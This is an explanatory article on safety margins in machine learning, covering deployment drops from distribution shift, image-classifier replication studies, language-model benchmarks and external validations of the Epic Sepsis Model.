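# Safety margins in machine learning: minimum performance requirements that allow for a drop after deployment

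## What a safety margin is and what it must cover

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To build one that reads chest X-rays, a developer adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the diagnoses doctors gave for many past X-rays. Before anyone relies on the model, the developer normally measures its performance and compares the result with some standard. A safety margin is the amount by which the performance required in testing exceeds what the job needs. The developer adds this margin because performance tends to fall once the model is used on real cases.

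The *minimum requirement* is the lowest performance that is acceptable in actual use. The *safety margin* is the amount by which performance before release must exceed it. If a clinic accepts a model that is right 90% of the time, and the developer refuses to release one that scores below 94% in testing, the minimum requirement is 90% and the safety margin is 4 percentage points. For a quantity that must stay low, such as an error rate, the test result must be below the limit by the safety margin. Whether 4 points is enough depends on how far performance will fall after release, which depends on why it falls.

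### Training, testing and use

A model's training data are the examples it learns from, and its score on them is the easiest to obtain and the least informative. A program that stored every training X-ray with its diagnosis would score 100% on those X-rays but could only guess about the next patient. Real models fall somewhere between memorizing examples and learning the underlying pattern, and the training score alone can't show a developer where.

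Learning theory measures the capacity of a family of models to memorise data by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) defines this as the size of the largest set of cases that the family can classify perfectly however the cases are labelled. If the training data form such a set, some model in the family will fit them perfectly even if the labels are random. Adding a margin to the required training score does not help in this case, because a model that has memorised its training data will pass whether the requirement is 0.90, 0.94 or 0.99.

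So developers keep some data out of training. A model's performance on that data is its *held-out test performance*, and requirements normally refer to it. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is the standard workaround because nobody knows the full distribution of cases (how often each kind of case turns up), so nobody can compute a model's expected error over it. The average error on a held-out set serves as an estimate, provided the set comes from the same distribution as the training data and shares no cases with it. The difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error on new data of the same kind is the *generalization gap*. A held-out score already includes the effect of that gap, so a margin on top of the score does not have to cover it. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National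 Academies, 2025) also recommends that a separate team, with its own data requirements, collect the cases for verification.

Performance can fall again between testing and use. The *deployment drop* is performance measured before release minus performance in use. Its most troublesome cause is *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases used to train and test a model and the cases it handles afterwards. The National Academies describe several ways this happens. The training data may cover some operating conditions poorly, as when a system trained on clean photographs of stop signs has to recognise them in harsh weather. Or the data may come from a simulator, because real examples of rare and dangerous situations are hard to collect. The mix of cases can also change. Training methods tend to increase accuracy on common cases by allowing more errors on rare ones, so the error rate rises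 if the rare ones become common. The National Academies' example is a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in a hospital that serves military veterans or people in rural areas.

### From bridges to models

The idea of a reserve is much older than machine learning. People have probably always built a little stronger than they needed to, but *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) dates the use of explicit numbers to roughly the second half of the nineteenth century. The earliest use of "safety factor" in the Oxford English Dictionary comes from an 1858 textbook by W. J. M. Rankine. In the 1860s a German railway engineer, A. Wöhler, recommended a factor of 2 for tension.

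Engineers express the reserve in two ways. The *safety factor* is the largest load a structure can bear without failing divided by the load it was designed for. The safety margin is the first load minus the second. A bridge designed for 1,000 tonnes that can bear 2,000 has a safety factor of 2 and a safety margin of 1,000 tonnes. In aviation the reserve is usually a difference, namely a minimum distance between aircraft. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) brought both definitions into the discussion of machine learning.

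Washington Roebling, the chief engineer of the Brooklyn Bridge, chose the reserve strength of its main cables and anchorages according to what could go wrong in each. He made the cables six times as strong as their load required. (Roebling called this a "margin of safety" of six times. In the terms just given, the safety factor is 6 and the safety margin is five times the load.) His *Report of the Chief Engineer of the New York & Brooklyn Bridge*, dated January 1877, explains what the cables' reserve had to cover. The weather would wear away the wire, the cables might have manufacturing flaws, and the load would probably grow beyond the first plan, as it nearly always does. The wire also had to stay within its elastic limit. The anchorages, where a mass of masonry holds down the cable ends, got a reserve of less than three times because, Roebling wrote, the engineers had only granite and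 gravity to deal with there.

The list did not include fraud by the wire supplier, J. Lloyd Haigh. *Brooklyn Bridge, Part 2* (Griggs, 2016) describes how he presented good wire for inspection and then delivered wire that the inspectors had already rejected. By the time Roebling's staff uncovered the fraud in the summer of 1878, as much as 221 tons of rejected wire had gone into the cables, and nobody could take it out. Haigh had to supply 150 extra wires for each cable free of charge. Roebling told the trustees that there remained "a margin of safety of at least five times" (quoted in *The Brooklyn Bridge Experiment*, Sayenga, 2018). The bridge opened in 1883 with the rejected wire in its cables, and the wire is still there.

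The strength tests were sound, but they were done on different wire from that used in the cables. Much the same problem arises when a model's test cases differ from the cases it handles in use.

Hansson gives the standard list of what a safety factor compensates for: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe loads and materials with probabilities, at least away from the extremes, but they cannot do this for mistakes in their own theory. Hansson remarks that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong. Similarly, statistical methods handle part of the drop in a model's performance after deployment well but help little with the rest.

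### The basic rule

Suppose a developer has good grounds to believe that the deployment drop will be at most some number $D$, and write $m$ for the minimum requirement. Then test performance of at least $m + D$ is enough, since

$$\text{performance in use} = \text{test performance} - \text{deployment drop} \ge (m + D) - D = m.$$

The arithmetic is trivial. What takes work is finding a $D$ that one can defend, and for that it helps to split the drop in two. Let $\hat{T}$ be the score that the developer measured on held-out data, $T$ the score that the model would average over an endless supply of cases of the same kind, and $U$ its expected score in use. Then

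$$\hat{T} - U = (\hat{T} - T) + (T - U).$$

The term $\hat{T} - T$ is sampling error. A test set is a finite draw of cases, and the draw may be lucky, so a model whose long-run score is 0.93 can easily score 0.94 on one test set. Statisticians can bound this error, though never with complete certainty. In the usual form of the bound, given by Redko and colleagues, the measured and true values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $\delta$ is the *permitted error rate*, the largest probability of failure the user will accept for the guarantee. A larger test set makes $\varepsilon$ smaller for the same $\delta$.

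Chance also affects performance after release. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that a deployed system meets a finite number of cases, and if that number is small, its actual performance may be much worse than its expected performance, even when the model is the best one possible. The basic rule protects the expected score but does not guarantee results on a small number of cases, such as the next ten patients.

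The term $T - U$ is the drop from distribution shift, and more test data of the same kind does not reduce it. A million X-rays from a university hospital would give a very precise estimate of the model's score on that hospital's patients but leave its score on rural patients as uncertain as before.

### How much a shift can cost

For a score between 0 and 1, the *total variation distance* between the distributions of cases in testing and in use gives a simple upper limit on the drop from shift. This distance is the largest difference between an event's probability in testing and its probability in use, over all possible events. One such event might be "the patient has pneumonia and the image is blurred". The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no cases in common. A case here includes the correct answer as well as the input, so the distance also depends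 on changes in which answers are correct.

The drop from shift is never larger than this distance. Xu (2020), in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, proves a slightly more general result in a few lines, and the argument carries over directly. Let $f(z)$ be the model's score on case $z$, let $P$ be the distribution of test cases and let $Q$ be the distribution of cases in use. Then

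$$T - U = \int f\,(P - Q) = \int \left(f - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(P - Q) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\int |P - Q| = d_{TV}(P, Q).$$

Subtracting one half from $f$ does not change the difference between its averages under $P$ and $Q$, because the probabilities in each add up to 1 and the subtracted amounts cancel. The score then lies between $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so no case can contribute more than half the difference between its two probabilities. The final expression equals the total variation distance. In Xu's general version, $f$ may take values in any bounded range, and the upper bound is the width of that range times the distance.

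For the clinic, the minimum requirement is 0.90. Suppose that the distance between test cases and real cases is at most 0.03, and that the sampling error is at most 0.01 at the chosen $\delta$. Then $D$ is 0.04, and the model needs a test score of at least 0.90 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.94. Going from 0.90 to 0.94 means cutting the error rate from 10% to 6%, which removes four in every ten errors. A margin raises the accuracy target, and meeting a higher target costs more. The National Academies describe the choice of target as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the error rate that results, and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the system.

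A safety margin on a score is also limited because a score cannot exceed 1, whereas Roebling could add wire to a bridge. With a minimum requirement of 0.90, no test score can cover a distance above 0.10. If the distance is 0.12, a model with a perfect test score could still fall to 0.88 in use. Once sampling error takes up 0.01, the largest distance that a margin can cover is 0.09. This limit is also why bridge safety factors do not transfer well to scores, since the largest possible factor above 0.90 is about 1.11. The factor also depends on whether one measures accuracy or error. Raising accuracy from 0.90 to 0.94 lowers error from 0.10 to 0.06, which is a difference of 0.04 by either measure but a factor of 1.04 in accuracy and 1.67 in error.

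The ceiling describes the worst case, and most shifts are milder. The score would drop by the full 0.03 only if 3% of the cases changed from ones the model handles perfectly to ones it gets completely wrong. The drop is well below the ceiling in an example from Mohseni and colleagues, with numbers added here. A developer tests a pneumonia detector in summer, when 10% of patients have the disease, and a hospital uses it in winter, when 20% do. Patients with pneumonia look the same in both seasons, and so do patients without it. The model correctly classifies 70% of the sick patients and 95% of the healthy ones, so its score drops by 0.025, from 0.925 in summer to 0.90 in winter. The total variation distance is 0.10, so if the developer knew only the distance, they would have to require a perfect score in summer to guarantee 0.90 in winter. If they also knew what kind of shift to expect, a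 margin of 0.025 would be enough.

Such knowledge is valuable because the distance itself is hard to estimate. Redko and colleagues note that it cannot be estimated from finite samples for arbitrary distributions, and that bounds based on it are very loose because they ignore the family of models being used. (They define the distance as twice the quantity used here, so values from their formulas must be halved.) *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) uses a narrower distance, which counts only differences on sets of inputs where two models from the chosen family would disagree. A developer can estimate this distance from unlabelled data, in effect by training a classifier to tell test inputs from inputs in use and measuring how well it separates them. But this requires inputs from actual use, which the developer may not have before release.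 The resulting bound also includes the error of the best single model on both kinds of data together, which depends on correct answers for the new cases.

The 0.03 in the clinic's calculation is therefore an assumption, unlike the 0.01. The National Academies similarly conclude that the validity of machine learning components in general rests partly on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. A developer can look at how far the performance of comparable models has dropped in the past, or decide what size of shift the model should withstand and state that choice openly.

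### Two meanings of "safety margin"

"Safety margin" also has a second meaning in machine learning. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the difference between a model's performance on its training set and its performance in operation. This margin measures a drop in performance, whereas the engineers' margin is a reserve against one. Suppose a model must score at least 0.94 in testing and 0.90 in use, and it scores 0.99 on its training data, 0.94 on held-out data and 0.91 in use. The engineers' safety margin is 0.04, which covers the 0.03 drop after deployment. In the other sense, the margin is 0.08, with 0.05 lost between training and testing and 0.03 between testing and use.

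A larger safety margin is safer, other things being equal, if the term means a reserve, but it is a bad sign if the term means the gap between training and operation. When the 2020 paper proposes robustness techniques to improve the safety margin, "improve" has to mean making the gap smaller. The 2021 survey by Mohseni and colleagues lists such techniques under "Enhancing Performance and Robustness" instead, which avoids the ambiguity. From here on, "safety margin" has the engineers' meaning, the reserve above the minimum requirement, and "deployment drop" means the loss in performance between testing and use.

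## Image classifiers retested on new data

One way to estimate the drop for the basic rule is to look at how far similar models' scores fell on new data. This works only if models with higher test scores also score higher on the new data. Otherwise, a higher required test score won't select better models. Researchers have checked this relationship between scores most thoroughly on image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph.

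### Rebuilding two test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for about ten years to compare classifiers. CIFAR-10 has pictures 32 pixels square in ten classes, such as frog and truck, while ImageNet's standard version has much larger pictures in 1,000 classes. Developers had tuned successive models against the same test images, so the scores might have become too high.

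The CIFAR-10 images came from a larger pool sorted by keyword. Recht and colleagues traced each image to its keyword and drew new images in nearly the same proportions, so stealth bombers, for example, made up about the same share of the airplane class as before. One author picked the images, as students had done for the original dataset, and another checked them, as the original researchers had done. The final set had 2,000 images.

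For the new ImageNet test set, the researchers downloaded 208,145 candidate images from Flickr, the source of nearly all the original test images. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 images and ticked those that showed a given object. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who ticked it. The researchers hid original test images in the grids, measured their selection frequencies, and chose 10,000 new images with a similar distribution of frequencies.

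Every model did worse on the new images. The 34 CIFAR-10 models lost between 3 and 15 percentage points, and the 67 ImageNet models lost roughly 11 to 14. But the order of the models hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5% and stayed first, while the weakest went from 83.3% to 67.9% and stayed last. Two straight lines summarise the results, with accuracies in percent:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{new} = 1.69 \cdot \text{old} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \text{new} = 1.11 \cdot \text{old} - 20.2$$

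The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. Both slopes exceed 1, so an extra point on the old test corresponded to more than one extra point on the new test.

Chance can't explain the drops, because sampling error on the new sets is only about one point. Overfitting to the old test images is also an unlikely cause, because it should have hurt the newest and most heavily tuned models most, and they lost the least accuracy. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount. The choice of images had a large effect. The team assembled two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidates, all correctly labelled. Across the three ImageNet sets, accuracy fell by 11.8 points when the average selection frequency was 0.73, fell by 3.2 points at 0.85, and rose by 2.1 points at 0.93.

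Part of the ImageNet drop came from how the new pictures were matched to the originals. About ten workers judged each picture, so its measured selection frequency was a noisy estimate, and matching on these estimates let in pictures that were harder than the originals. After correcting for this, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Pictures that show several objects may account for some of the rest, according to work that Anzaku (2024) discusses in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*. These corrections affect the explanation for the drop more than the size of the margin needed, because the models still lost about 12 points on clear, correctly labelled photographs from the same website, and real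 users don't screen their photographs for difficulty.

A developer would have had little warning of the drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the old CIFAR-10 images from the new ones, and the best was right only 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet a 15-point drop implies a total variation distance of at least 0.15 between the old and new distributions, and at that distance an ideal classifier that also saw the labels would be right at least 57.5% of the time.

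### From a requirement to a test score

The fitted lines can be run backwards. If a model must reach accuracy $m$ on the new CIFAR-10 images, the test accuracy to demand is $(m + 72.7)/1.69$. For $m = 90$ this gives $162.7/1.69 = 96.3$, a safety margin of 6.3 points. Other requirements give other margins:

| Images | Required on new images (%) | Test accuracy to demand (%) | Safety margin (points) |
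|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 84.4 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 90.4 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 96.3 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 63.2 | 13.2 |
| ImageNet | 60 | 72.3 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | 70 | 81.3 | 11.3 |

If a developer saw CIFAR-10 models in the 80% accuracy range lose 10 points on new data and applied a 10-point margin to every model, the margin would be too large for a model that has to reach 90% and too small for one that has to reach 70%.

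A fitted line also runs through the middle of the points, so some models fall below it. Of the fourteen CIFAR-10 models that scored at least 96.3% on the old test, three fell short of 90% on the new one, scoring between 89.5% and 89.8%. All ten models that scored 96.9% or above on the old test exceeded 90% by a comfortable margin. The three shortfalls are within sampling error, but a cautious developer would still require a score closer to 97% on the old test.

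The straight lines can't be right everywhere. The CIFAR-10 line predicts 96.3% accuracy for a model with a perfect test score and a negative accuracy for a model that scores 40%. Recht and colleagues got a better fit by converting each accuracy $a$ to $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This *probit* scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain.

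They also offer a simple model of why a line might appear on that scale. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a classifier with skill $s$ gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. Averaging over images gives an accuracy of $\Phi\big((s-\mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}\big)$. Writing this down for the old test set (1) and the new one (2) and eliminating $s$ gives

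$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}\;\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}}) + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

A slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5 mean that the new images are harder but equally varied. A model with 98% accuracy then drops by 4 points, a model with 80% by about 17, and a model with 50% by 19. The shift is the same for all three, but a strong model's accuracy falls less because few images are near the limit of its ability.

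### How far the line extends

Rebuilding a test set by its original procedure is a mild shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) studied many other shifts, using more than 3,000 trained models. It fitted a line relating original scores to new ones on the probit scale and measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for. $R^2$ was 0.997 for 1,060 CIFAR-10 models on another rebuilt test set, and 0.990 for images with artificial fog. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classify satellite pictures, tested on later years and on the worst-performing region of the world. The fit was looser for wildlife cameras in new locations, at 0.88 for models with earlier training on ImageNet and 0.54 for models without it.

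Changing a model's design, settings or length of training, or training it on as little as 1% of the data, changed its accuracy on both the old and new data but kept it on the same line. This suggests a way to set a margin using little compute. A developer could train many small models, score them on the old and new data, fit the line, and read off the test score a large model needs to meet the minimum on the new data. This requires labels for the new data, but there may be a way to do without them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree with each other follows nearly the same line, and agreement can be measured without labels.

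Miller and colleagues also describe a setting in which a line must appear. Cases of two classes form two round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, adds a displacement of length $\beta$ in a random direction, and multiplies the spread by $\gamma$. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

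$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks as $d$ grows, because a random direction in many dimensions rarely lines up with a particular classifier's weaknesses. The linear relationship can fail if an adversary picks the direction after seeing the classifier, or if the noise changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. When Miller and colleagues tested the effect of shape on CIFAR-10, noise that was equal in all directions gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44, while noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93.

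The worst exception is Camelyon17, a set of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals that stain and scan their slides differently. Models classify whether each image patch contains tumour. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%, so no margin on the familiar-hospital score can separate the good models in that group from the useless ones.

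### Equal scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out test performance, so that which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Thirty copies of a much larger model, first trained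 on some 300 million images, varied less under pixelation, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but theirs was 1.9 points when the contrast changed. Ordinary test scores barely helped predict which copies would do well on the altered images. In a smaller experiment on eye scans, ten near-identical models also differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test.

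This is consistent with Miller's lines, because a scatter of two or three points barely lowers $R^2$ when models range from 21% to 83%. But if a developer is choosing among five candidates that all score about 76%, the differences they see are all scatter. The line therefore helps with a decision between a weak model and a strong one, and much less with a decision between two strong ones. The scatter also occurs between individual training runs. If a developer measures the drop on one copy and releases another, the margin would also have to cover two standard deviations of the pixelation result, or almost 5 points. It is easier to stress-test the exact copy that will be released.

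A higher test score can also go with a lower score on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to Camelyon17 with ten networks trained from different random seeds. They retrained the last layer of each network with ten more seeds, for one to ten passes over the data. Within nearly every network, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the hospitals in the training data and lowered it at the new one. They found inverse relations to some extent in four of five further datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern partly because those studies compared models trained for a fixed time and plotted all the seeds together. When Teney and colleagues plotted their own results that way, the trend disappeared.

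Higher accuracy in testing can go with lower accuracy in use when models rely on a feature that helps in testing but misleads in use. Suppose cows mostly stand on grass in the test photographs and on sand in users' photographs. A model that relies more on grass to recognize cows will score higher in testing but make more mistakes in use. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to make the relation negative. In such cases, a larger safety margin does harm because the stricter test rejects the models that would work better in use.

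Teney and colleagues relate the patterns to the kind of shift. Mild shifts produce the rising line. If several features work equally well in testing but not equally well in use, models with the same test score perform differently after deployment. If a useful feature becomes misleading, the line slopes downward. Under a very severe shift, every model fails, whatever its test score. To use a fitted line, a developer therefore has to know roughly what shift is coming, as with the total variation bound.

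### Current models

Today's language and vision models learn from vast collections of text and images before being tested on a particular task, and several recent studies check whether the earlier relation still holds for them. The ranking of models has held up best. *YourBench* (2025), the closest to a repeat of the ImageNet experiment, describes a system that writes new exam questions from source documents. Its developers used the system to rebuild seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. The new questions were harder, but eight models came out in exactly the same order on average. For single subjects, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.38, so an overall score is weak support for a margin in one subject, such as law.

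*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports a similar result for agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps. In a planning contest with 20 teams, public and private rankings correlated, but private scores were 11.3 points lower on average. The 20 teams had only eight different public scores. A companion contest in carrying out the plans had too few entries to show whether the rankings correlated, with a 95% interval for the correlation from −0.64 to 0.45.

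Overfitting to test sets is a bigger worry than it was in 2019. Recht and colleagues found no sign that years of tuning had overfitted image classifiers to the old test sets, but those classifiers had not trained on the test images, whereas a language model may have trained on its test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that current scores mix memorised questions with real generalisation, and it recommends withheld questions in varied wording. A safety margin on a memorised score gives no protection, because such a score, like training accuracy, doesn't measure performance on new data.

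Accuracy still drops sharply when test images are deliberately chosen to be unusual. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 86.7% on ordinary images, 74.9% on a set of unusual ones and 58.9% on a harder set. If the drop were 28 points at every starting score, even a model that scored 100% on ordinary images would score only 72% on the harder set. *BioBench* (2025) compares 46 vision models on ecological tasks such as identifying species, and ImageNet accuracy accounts for only 34% of the variation in their scores. Between two of the strongest models, the one with the higher ImageNet score does worse on the ecological tasks about 30% of the time. The tasks are new as well as the images, so this doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues, but it does limit how well a conservation group can predict a model's performance from its ImageNet score.

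Miller and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect that a line found for one shift would also appear for similar ones. However, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compares language models' results on several shifted test sets, after removing the part that ordinary test performance already predicts, and finds no general trend in what is left. Doing unusually well on one shifted test was little guide to performance on another. A margin based on the drop measured for one kind of change may therefore not cover another.

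Larger models seem to handle small changes better. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares models' accuracy with how consistently they answer reworded questions. Among models of up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent, with a correlation of −0.51. Among larger models, the correlation was 0.79. Random seeds also seem to matter less than D'Amour's results might suggest. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models and found them highly consistent apart from a few outliers. But models with the same average accuracy can still give different answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example where two copies of a model were both 60% accurate but only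 20% of their predictions overlapped.

The relation is weakest between test scores and results in real use, where a margin matters most. *TRUEBench* (2025), a test of office-type tasks, ranks models much as two difficult exams do, with correlations above 0.9, but its correlation with the votes of people comparing chatbot answers is 0.74. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) finds that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles don't reliably win more of those votes. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) looks more directly at real use, examining 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, where systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to be reliably useful. These cases can't show how common such failures are, but they point to a difficulty that the image experiments didn't have, since those measured accuracy both times. If a hospital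 tests a model on exam questions but cares whether patients do better, the drop can't be expressed in points, and nobody can set a margin until someone measures the same thing before and after release.

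## A hospital sepsis model and an eye-screening device

The Epic Sepsis Model was already running in hundreds of US hospitals when independent researchers first published a check of its accuracy. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, built the model to warn them sooner. The model computes a weighted sum of data from a patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medications, and converts it into a score from 0 to 100. It updates the score about every 15 minutes, and the software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

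Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the trade publication Fierce Healthcare. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Ties count half. If $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the two patients' scores, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-).$$

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the alert threshold or on how common sepsis is, because it only compares pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without.

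Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured the model's AUC at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64).

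At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays (6,971). It caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709, so its *sensitivity*, the share of patients with sepsis it flagged, was 33%. Doctors who examined each flagged patient once would see about eight patients for every one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reported that they would need 109 evaluations per case if they examined patients again each time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

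Epic's AUC figures were 0.13 to 0.20 higher than the one from Michigan, so a safety margin of that size would have covered the drop. A hospital that needed an AUC of 0.75 in use would have had to require 0.88 to 0.95 before deployment, and would have rejected the model. The model lost between half and three-fifths of its advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5.

A margin on the AUC would still not have limited the number of false alarms. If a fraction $\pi$ of patients develop sepsis, and the *specificity* is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model leaves alone, then the share of alerts that are correct is

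$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}.$$

The model's specificity at Michigan was 83%, and 12% of its alerts were correct. In a hospital where only 3% of patients develop sepsis, about 6% of alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity, and doctors would examine about 18 patients for each case they found, instead of eight. A hospital that cares about false alarms therefore needs a separate minimum for the share of alerts that are correct.

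### Why the figures differ

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had defined sepsis differently, but he did not accuse the company of a mistake. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices vary, and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The gap of 0.13 to 0.20 therefore reflects both a real drop after deployment and the difference in definitions.

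An earlier evaluation gives some idea of how the definition of sepsis affects the AUC. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis in five Colorado hospitals and found an AUC of 0.73. One author worked for Epic. The hospitals also differed from Michigan's, so the definition may not account for all of the difference in AUC. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared definitions more directly, using a later version of the model. On the same 198,494 hospital encounters, with the same scores, the AUC was 0.85 under the CDC's definition, 0.89 under an international consensus definition called Sepsis-3, and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality measure.

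The timing of the scores had an even larger effect. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). When they counted every score up to discharge, the original model's AUC was 0.87. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62, almost the same as in the 2021 study. They then removed scores from after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

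The original model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a high score could partly reflect that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Records also contain less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. But warnings came late at other sites too. In Colorado, the score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test, a common check for sepsis. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes.

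The model's performance also varies between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applied the Sepsis-3 definition at four health systems and reports AUCs for the original model from 0.65 to 0.84. That range is about as wide as the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. If every hospital has to meet the minimum, the margin must be large enough for the hospital where the model performs worst.

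| Evaluation of the original model | How sepsis was identified | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's reported figures | Billing codes | 0.76–0.83 |
| Bennett and colleagues, Colorado | Diagnosis codes | 0.73 |
| Wong, Otles and colleagues, Michigan | CDC criteria, or diagnosis codes plus clinical signs | 0.63 |
| Kamran and colleagues, Michigan, all scores | CDC or Medicare criteria | 0.87 |
| The same, before sepsis criteria were met | CDC or Medicare criteria | 0.62 |
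| The same, before signs of treatment | CDC or Medicare criteria | 0.47 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four health systems | Sepsis-3 | 0.65–0.84 |

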